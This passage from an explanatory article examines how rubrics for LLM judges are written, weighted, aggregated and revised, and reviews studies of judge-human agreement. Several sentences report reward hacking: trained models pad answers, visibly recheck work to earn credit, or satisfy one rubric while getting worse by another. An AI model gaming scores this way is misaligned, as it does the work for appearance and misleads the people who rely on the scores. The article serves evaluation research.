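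When the judge and the psychologists disagreed, the judge most often gave 2 where the psychologists gave 1. It was too generous when a criterion was only partly met. The psychologists had been told to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may have contributed to the difference if the judge's prompt had no such rule.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Their judges grade research plans on ten criteria, and a plan meets a criterion only if the relevant part follows all seven general guidelines, which require, for example, enough detail, a good justification and no wasted effort. The human annotators generally accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They passed 79.8% of the criteria for one model's plans. On a related set of computer science goals, a panel of three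 LLM judges passed 35.7% for the same model. The panel's majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.297 with the human consensus.

Goel and colleagues describe the annotators as lenient, but the judges could also be called too strict, because the two groups applied different standards to partly met criteria. The seven guidelines turn one check into several. If a passage had a 90% chance of satisfying each guideline independently, it would satisfy all seven only 48% of the time.

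The same study shows that judges can err in either direction. Smaller judges were too lenient until the researchers told them to list a plan's weaknesses before marking the criteria. A prompt with two levels should therefore state whether a partly met criterion counts as met. The shop could write, "Answer yes only if the reply says where to find the label."

It's often better to split a criterion that covers two items, because a middle mark for "mentions the label and the receipt" doesn't show which item is missing. *HeartBench* (2025), a test of how models handle personal conversations, writes criteria for each conversation and allows only two verdicts on each criterion. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority of human experts on 87% of the criteria.

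Severity is harder to split, and more levels may suit it better. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use stored memories, has five levels for harmful uses but only three for helpful ones: failure, partial success and success. Its researchers tried scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples and chose five points because three judges agreed with each other most on that scale. They didn't compare the scales with human scores at that stage, so the test measured only agreement among the judges.

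### Sums and weights

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to combine verdicts:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The rule raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Sharma and colleagues use the same sum, but with sᵢ = 0.5 for a partly met criterion.

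Gunjal and colleagues set out a scheme for choosing the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025):

| Type of criterion | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid | 5 |
| Important | Reasoning, completeness or clarity that strongly affects quality | 3 to 4 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 |

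Pitfall criteria need careful wording because, in this scheme, one can begin "Does not mention", so that a response meets it by leaving something out. A judge that takes "met" to mean "good" would reverse the penalty. To prevent this, the HealthBench prompt in the rubric-interference paper specifies that a response meets a negative criterion only if it shows the bad behaviour.

Suppose the shop's assistant could send a customer one of two replies. The plain reply gives every instruction correctly in one paragraph. The friendly reply has a numbered list and a warm closing line, but wrongly gives the deadline as 60 days.

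| Criterion | Weight | Plain reply | Friendly reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline as 30 days | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains where to print the label | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the receipt | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a numbered list | 1 | No | Yes |
| Ends with a friendly line | 1 | No | Yes |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Plain reply | Friendly reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
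| Equal weights | 60% | 80% | Friendly |
| The weights above | 87% | 67% | Plain |
| The weights above, with a maximum of 40% if the deadline is wrong | 87% | 40% | Plain |
| Pareto dominance | – | – | Neither |

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a similar example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria make this worse, because equal weights then credit the same property more than once.

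Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good responses from bad ones on every criterion, but by different amounts. Suppose it gives good and bad responses 0.9 and 0.1 for the deadline, but 0.6 and 0.5 for the receipt. The deadline then affects the total eight times as much. Converting each score to yes or no removes the imbalance but creates many ties, since five equally weighted criteria then allow only six different totals.

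### Caps and gates

Even with weights, a response can make up for a serious fault with points from other criteria. The friendly reply still gets 67%, which would pass if the shop accepted anything above 60%. A cap limits the total when a response fails an essential criterion, and a gate can reduce the total to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets the score to zero if the response scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. HeartBench similarly gives zero for a fundamental failure, such as writing the user's side of the conversation. A milder option in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group criteria that belong together and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. The shop could group the label, the receipt and the deadline, since a customer needs all three.

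Each extra gate raises the risk that one wrong verdict decides the whole score. If a judge correctly recognises each of three essential points 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect reply has a 14% chance of failing at least one. Gates therefore work better for checks the judge rarely gets wrong, such as whether the reply states a 30-day deadline, than for checks such as whether the tone is appropriate.

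Summed scores also favour long answers, because each extra sentence might meet another criterion. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, length correlated with score at about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three research systems. The longer reports may simply have contained more of what the criteria required. But a model trained on such scores can learn to add material whether or not the reader needs it. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer in early experiments and imposed a 750-word limit.

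*Eat Your Precision* (2026) changes the weights instead. Rubrics usually list many things a good answer should contain and only a few it should avoid, so padding an answer loses few points. The method has the judge raise the penalties until a fault loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the positive criteria that the penalty guards. The weights then depend partly on the judge's opinion, which makes them harder to check than weights a person has fixed.

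Another option is to limit how much each type of criterion can contribute to the score. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, give standard steps a total of 0.8 points, unusually good steps 1 point and known errors −1 point. They divide each total by the number of criteria of that type, so adding more criteria of one type doesn't change its total.

Xie and colleagues also show that a single total can hide differences between the steps of a solution. In a sample of 1,000 maths solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. One score for the whole solution rewards or penalises all of its steps alike. After training on total rubric scores, a model repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its work in 48.1% of its attempts at a set of competition problems, because visible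 checking earned credit. Scoring each step separately cut this to 26.5%, though the new method also changed how it combined the rubric score with the correctness of the answer.

### An overall score after the checks

The judge can also combine the criteria into one score itself. Gunjal and colleagues distinguish explicit aggregation, which uses a fixed formula, from implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole checklist and gives one score. A prompt can ask for the separate verdicts first and then the overall score.

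This lets the judge make exceptions that a formula can't. If the customer has already packed the receipt, the judge can overlook its absence. Asgari and colleagues' test on RAGTruth gives some support for this. Their judge passed 75.0% of the faithful answers when it applied ten checks as a whole, but only 41.2% when an answer had to pass every check. However, requiring every check is very strict, and an answer could also have passed with one failed check if the checks had been added up.

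The disadvantage is that the judge's general impression can influence the score again. The judge might correctly record that the deadline is wrong and still give the friendly reply a 4 out of 5. The rubric can reduce this risk by setting limits, such as "If the deadline is wrong, the score can't be higher than 2", and a program can check whether the score follows them.

A fixed formula is also easier to correct. If the shop stores the judge's separate verdicts, it can test different weights and caps against replies its staff have already ranked, without calling the judge again. Every change to the rule would require grading the replies again if the judge gave the final score itself.

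## Whether a clearer rubric brings the judge closer to people

A clearer rubric leaves less to interpret, so judges that use it should agree more with each other, though not necessarily with people. If the shop's rubric clearly told judges to ignore a missing receipt, every judge might comply while the shop's staff kept failing replies that left it out.

### The repair loop

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes a cycle for improving prompts: define what a good output is, test, diagnose the failures and fix them. For a judge's rubric, the cycle usually looks like this:

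1. Collect the responses on which the judge and human graders disagree.
2. Sort the disagreements by cause.
3. Change one clause or score anchor.
4. Retest the judge on responses that played no part in the change.

Sorting comes before editing because new wording corrects only some of the causes. The shop might find these:

| What the shop finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passes replies that mention the label without saying where to print it, and staff fail them. | The criterion leaves this open. | Add the requirement to the criterion. |
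| The judge's explanation is right, but its verdict is the opposite. | The judge mixed up what "met" means. | Reword the criterion so that "yes" is the good answer. |
| The judge accepts a 60-day deadline, although the rubric gives 30. | The judge broke a clear rule. | Try a better model. |
| The verdict changes from run to run. | Random variation | Average several runs. |
| Staff passed a reply with a 60-day deadline. | Staff overlooked the error. | Correct the label. |

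In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge and a human annotator disagreed on 102 of 521 fields in bibliography entries. In 44 of those, the judge rejected a field that the human called a partial match. Most of the difference arose because the human, unlike the judge, gave partial credit for a related type of publication and for citing a paper's preprint instead of its published version. Adding a sentence to the rubric about each case could address both.

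Sometimes a single label confuses annotators. The annotators for *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the label "no regression" for answers that were right from the start. Some took it to mean that performance hadn't got worse, so the researchers renamed it "already correct".

Changing one clause at a time shows which change made the difference. The retest should include responses that the judge already graded correctly, because an edit can cause the judge to get them wrong. When Commey added general rules to a prompt for answering questions using documents, the number of test cases that the small model Qwen 2.5 passed fell from 26 of 30 to 9. That prompt was for an application, but editing a judge's prompt carries the same risk.

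A small improvement may also be due to chance. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), rerunning the same rubric changed 5.5% of a judge's labels on medical answers, more than switching to a terser wording did. Before concluding that an edit helped, a team should run the old rubric twice to see how much the verdicts vary between runs.

The retest needs new responses because anyone who tries enough edits will find one that happens to suit the old responses. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of all responses. In a sample of 100, chance typically moves that figure by about 4 points. If the shop tries 20 rewordings that make no real difference, and their results vary independently, the best one will show about 87% agreement. On new responses, it will return to about 80%.

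Commey recommends running a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases after every change. A team that uses the results to choose its edits needs a second set for the final test, because the first has become a development set.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Human labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to find unclear clauses by looking only at where LLM judges disagree with each other. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting such clauses helps. Their judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with human labels:

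| Dataset | What the judges graded | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 400 news summaries on four qualities | Average of three experts |
| HealthBench | 1,000 medical responses, each on one criterion | Majority of physicians |
| USR | 360 replies in conversations on six qualities | Average of three annotators |

The researchers turned the rubrics into lists of short clauses, 75 in all. On a fifth of the material, five judges gave a verdict on each clause. The researchers measured disagreement by counting the pairs of judges whose verdicts differed. If three judges pass a response and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree. For each quality, they selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of the list.

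Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each selected clause once, given the responses on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the new clause came with up to two pairs of examples, each with one response that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed. Nobody used human labels to choose or edit the clauses.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so the study needed a control. For this, the same model followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 clauses chosen at random from those not selected, matching the 23 selected clauses it had rewritten.

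The judges then graded the remaining four-fifths of the material. No news article or conversation appeared in both parts, so no edit was tested on a text it had been fitted to. Han and Kim had set their hypotheses and tests beforehand in a dated protocol, but they didn't enter it in an outside registry. They counted a change in agreement among judges as an effect only if alpha moved by at least 0.05 and the 95% interval excluded zero. The experiment took 129,770 requests.

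The table gives the nine planned comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Among judges, against the original rubric | Among judges, against the control | With people, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
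| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed rubric clauses made the judges agree more with each other, while rewriting other clauses didn't. The study detected no increase in the judges' agreement with the experts. Results on the other datasets didn't meet the criterion for an effect. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

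The control matched people slightly better than the version with rewritten disputed clauses on all three datasets. On SummEval, tau was 0.516 for the control and 0.494 for the rewritten version. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that more agreement among judges brings them closer to people.

Turning the SummEval rubric into a list may itself have lowered the judge's agreement with people. Tau was 0.501 with the original text and 0.480 with the list before any rewriting, though this difference, too, could be chance. Rewriting the disputed clauses may then have recovered a little of that loss.

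Rewriting a clause can make it clearer but give it the wrong meaning. Suppose two of the shop's judges take "clear" to mean short, and three take it to mean that no step is missing. If the editor model rewrites the clause to mean "short", all five will agree, but they will be wrong if staff meant that no step should be missing. The editor model can't determine which reading is right without human labels. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

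Their experiment leaves open whether rewriting helps when human labels guide it. It also can't rule out a small gain, since the interval for SummEval reaches +0.021 and the test summaries came from only 20 news articles. On HealthBench, the five rewritten criteria applied to just 15% of the test items, and none of them came with examples. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that those three read alike.

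One of their preparatory checks shows a fault that comparing verdicts might not explain. A HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a response asked follow-up questions and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Haiku's explanation shows that the problem lies in turning "fail" into an output value, so describing follow-up questions more clearly wouldn't help.

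### Letting human labels guide the edits

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) comes close to comparing judges with and without labels. Its judges are short programs that a language model writes to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. When no labelled passages were available, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that human assessors had given the highest. With labels, they did so for fewer than 9%.

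On one topic, programs written without labels gave credit mainly to passages that named advocates for families or parents. The labelled passages showed that the assessors also accepted victim and nurse advocates, and programs written with those labels accepted a wider range. A clearer topic statement could have included these other advocates only if its author already knew what the assessors would accept. But a program follows its rules literally, so an LLM judge might gain less from the same labels.

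*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to revise an LLM judge's rubric automatically. The method divides a prompt into blocks, and a user can lock any block that mustn't change. In each round, one model describes what worked and what failed in a batch of graded examples, and another proposes edits to single blocks. The program scores every new version on a separate validation set and carries the best ones into the next round.

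They applied this to HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Six frozen models served as judges, from medium-sized open models to Claude Opus 4.6. The score for each version of the rubric was the rank correlation with the human ratings on 400 responses, averaged over the five qualities:

| How the rubric was made | Average correlation with people |
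|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.555 |
| Best of 1 to 15 rewrites from a single round | 0.476 to 0.546 |
| Many rounds, keeping one version each time | 0.610 |
| Many rounds, keeping several new versions | 0.673 |
| Many rounds, keeping several versions, old or new | 0.674 |

A single round of rewriting made the rubric worse on average, even when the program chose from 15 attempts. The program discarded the original rubric, so it couldn't go back when every rewrite was worse. Repeated testing against human ratings produced a gain of 0.119.

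The improved rubric contained four new kinds of rule:

- Complexity and verbosity only describe a response, so a low score on them must not lower the overall score.
- The judge should start from a high score. Before giving a 3, it must name a central claim that is clearly wrong, and if it can't, it must give a 4.
- The judge follows four steps, from whether the response is on topic to whether it has a flaw the judge can name. Each step sets a minimum score.
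- A response can earn the top overall score in either of two ways: by doing well on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, or by having a high enough average.

The experiment doesn't show which rules helped. Two of them concern the overall score, which wasn't part of the correlation the program was maximising. The rule about starting high is meant to correct harshness, but it could raise a rank correlation only by changing the order of the responses. The results also don't show whether the judges' scores ended up closer in level to the human scores.

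The gain is probably somewhat overstated as well, because the program chose the rubric using the same 400 responses that produced the final figure. Acharya and colleagues note that this kind of selection biases a score upwards, and they give no result on fresh responses for this task. But with 400 responses, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by only 0.03 to 0.04, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. They also didn't test a version that went through as many rounds of revision without human ratings, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the ratings and how much from repeated revision.

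In another of their tests, they put a locked company rule into a prompt for classifying film reviews. Obeying the rule lowered the accuracy score that the program was maximising. After edits to the rest of the prompt, the model followed the rule in 66.8% of cases, down from 96.5%, even though the rule's text had not changed. The retest after editing a long rubric should therefore also cover the unedited clauses.

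### Rubrics tuned to prefer expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tuned rubrics without human ratings. They removed a section from a published research paper, had a model write a replacement, and assumed that a good judge would prefer the original. LLM judges that compared the two directly chose the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6% of cases. With rubrics generated from a prompt that GPT-5.6 had written, the model's version won every time.

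They then revised the prompt that generates the rubrics. In each of seven rounds, a model received information on how far the human section had outscored the other one and where the rubrics had failed. On five papers held out of the revision, the human sections started 4.2 points behind and led by 2.76 in the best round. The early rubrics listed the whole paper's claims and results, so they rewarded sections that repeated all of them. The later ones rewarded selecting only what belonged in the section.

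The target here is who wrote the text rather than how readers rate it, so a rubric could succeed by rewarding any writing habit that distinguishes researchers from language models, whether or not readers care about it. The revising model had instructions to avoid superficial signs of authorship, but they don't guarantee that it did.

Some of their results suggest that the rubrics do measure quality. The lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers and only 0.37 for poorly written ones. They also trained a model to write sections that score well on the rubrics. In blind comparisons, readers preferred its writing to the untrained model's for 16 of 18 paper sections, and preferred that of a model trained the same way on stories for 19 of 20. However, the readers had co-written the study, and they compared the models' writing without checking the judge's scores against their own.

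However, a model trained on the first set of tuned rubrics scored 11.0 on that set, on a scale where the human section gets 10. Its score on the next set fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0 after. A writer could therefore satisfy the first rubrics while getting worse by the standard of the second.

The judge model also mattered. The tuned rubrics worked with both GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1, the Meta model used to develop them. But with the smaller Qwen3.5 27B as the judge, model-written stories and encyclopedia articles still beat the human ones.

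### Rubrics that models write or expand

Models can also write criteria without any feedback from people. When a model expanded the human-written criteria in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark of research reports, agreement with the annotators fell for all three research systems:

| System that wrote the reports | Human-written criteria, macro F1 | Criteria expanded by a model, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
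| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.721 | 0.528 |

With the expanded criteria, the judge did little better than random guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the added qualifiers and examples shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

Han and Kim also had a model rewrite whole rubrics, but told it not to add new requirements. The judge's agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each dataset. Together, the two results suggest that rewording does less harm than adding requirements. Asgari and colleagues' test fits this explanation, since the model-written checks that failed nearly every correct security report required unnecessary content.

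In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics from scratch for four kinds of text, a set-up they call GER-Eval. The models usually produced five to eight sensible criteria, most of which matched criteria people had written. They also applied their own rubrics fairly consistently, whether or not the prompt included scored examples.

Different models often apply the same rubric differently, though. When all five models graded conversations using criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.39 to 0.81 across criteria. For summaries of biomedical papers, it never exceeded 0.18. Criteria such as "accuracy" and "terminology use" require knowledge of the subject, which a definition doesn't supply.

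Siro and colleagues compared judges with people using the human-written rubrics. The correlations were about 0.8 for conversations and between −0.09 and 0.30 for biomedical summaries. These results don't show whether a model would have agreed with people more or less if it had used its own rubric.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked judges to write a rubric for each question before comparing answers. This reduced conflicting verdicts when the same pair was shown in the opposite order by 16.1%, and contradictions within a ranking by 11.0%. Across models, the more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate on benchmarks with established answers, but making a particular judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

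### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Editing a rubric might also change a judge's verdicts without making the judge read the response more carefully. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the response. It did better than chance on both HealthBench and Sharma and colleagues' research questions, even after the researchers corrected for unequal numbers of passes and fails.

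This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most replies about returns will mention a deadline and few will cite consumer law, so anyone could often guess the verdict from the criterion alone.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested this more directly. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that didn't. The judge should have given opposite verdicts on the two responses, but it did so in only 37.7% of the pairs. They also kept the response the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another.

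The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, so the rates may be a poor guide to current judges. Another small model wrote the test responses and the reversed criteria, and some may not have come out as intended, although the researchers checked their quality. Still, the test is easy to copy. The shop could take a good reply, change 30 days to 60, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. A judge that doesn't respond to such changes can't be relied on, even if its average score matches the staff's.

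### When the human labels are wrong or divided

The loop uses human labels as the standard, but they can be wrong. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop accepts returns after 60 days. One reply correctly says "No", and the other is a friendly paragraph about postage that doesn't answer the question. If a hurried grader scores the paragraph higher, fitting the rubric to that label would lead the judge to reward non-answers.

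Rao and Callison-Burch found human labels that contradicted the raters' rubric. Raters gave the top mark for correctness to an answer that falsely claimed an SD card needs no power supply. Three LLM judges followed the rubric and withheld the top mark because of that claim. In another dataset, the rubric told raters to judge whether a response was understandable without considering whether it was well formed, but the raters failed responses that contradicted themselves. No judge matched the raters on more than 8 (34.8%) of the 23 items they had failed.

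The SD card label comes from HelpSteer2, the dataset that Acharya and colleagues used. In a sample of 90 HelpSteer2 responses, the correctness and helpfulness labels had a correlation of 0.94, even though the instructions for correctness tell raters to check facts. A rubric tuned on these labels could therefore improve its score for correctness by rewarding helpfulness. The new rule that a response gets at least a 4 unless a central claim is clearly wrong may partly reproduce the raters' habit of overlooking minor errors.

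Whether that is a fault depends on what the judge is for. A judge should copy people's habits if it is used to predict how they will rate a response, but not if it is used to catch false claims. In the second case, the labels need correcting before anyone edits the rubric.

People also disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% and 66% in two widely used sets of human preferences. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that combining divided ratings into one label can make a judge appear to match or surpass human raters. For example, if three people score a reply 1, 3 and 5, a judge that gives it a 3 matches their average exactly, even though the three disagree. Reporting results separately for items on which raters agreed and items on which they disagreed avoids this problem.

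Disagreement among raters can also mean that the rubric needs work. Two annotators for *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* couldn't reliably distinguish partly corrected answers from unchanged or worse ones. The researchers attributed this to the written rubric, not the annotators, and based their results on a simpler two-label distinction. If people can't apply a clause consistently, the rubric's writers should decide what it means before testing whether a judge follows it.

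### Testing the same edits with and without labels

Han and Kim had a control but didn't use human labels to make edits. Acharya and colleagues used human labels but had no such control. A better experiment would combine the two designs. Starting from one rubric, the same editor model would rewrite the same number of clauses in four ways:

| Version | Which clauses it rewrites | What the editor sees |
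|---|---|---|
| A | Those on which judges disagree with each other | Responses and the judges' reasons |
| B | The same clauses as in A | The same material and the human labels |
| C | Those on which judges disagree with people | Responses, the judges' reasons and the human labels |
| D | Clauses chosen at random | Responses, the judges' reasons and the human labels |

Several people would label the test responses independently, and no text used for editing would appear in the test. The researchers would measure both the order and the level of the scores. They would also need far more than 20 source texts, since halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many texts.

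If people's labels are needed to settle what a clause means, B should match people better than A, even if the judges agree with each other equally well under both. If labels mainly help to find the faulty clauses, C should beat B. D would show how much of the improvement comes from giving the editor labels, whichever clauses it rewrites. A team could also use the same labels to calibrate the original rubric's scores. If that matched people better than all four versions, the labels would be more useful for adjusting the judge's scores than for rewriting its instructions.
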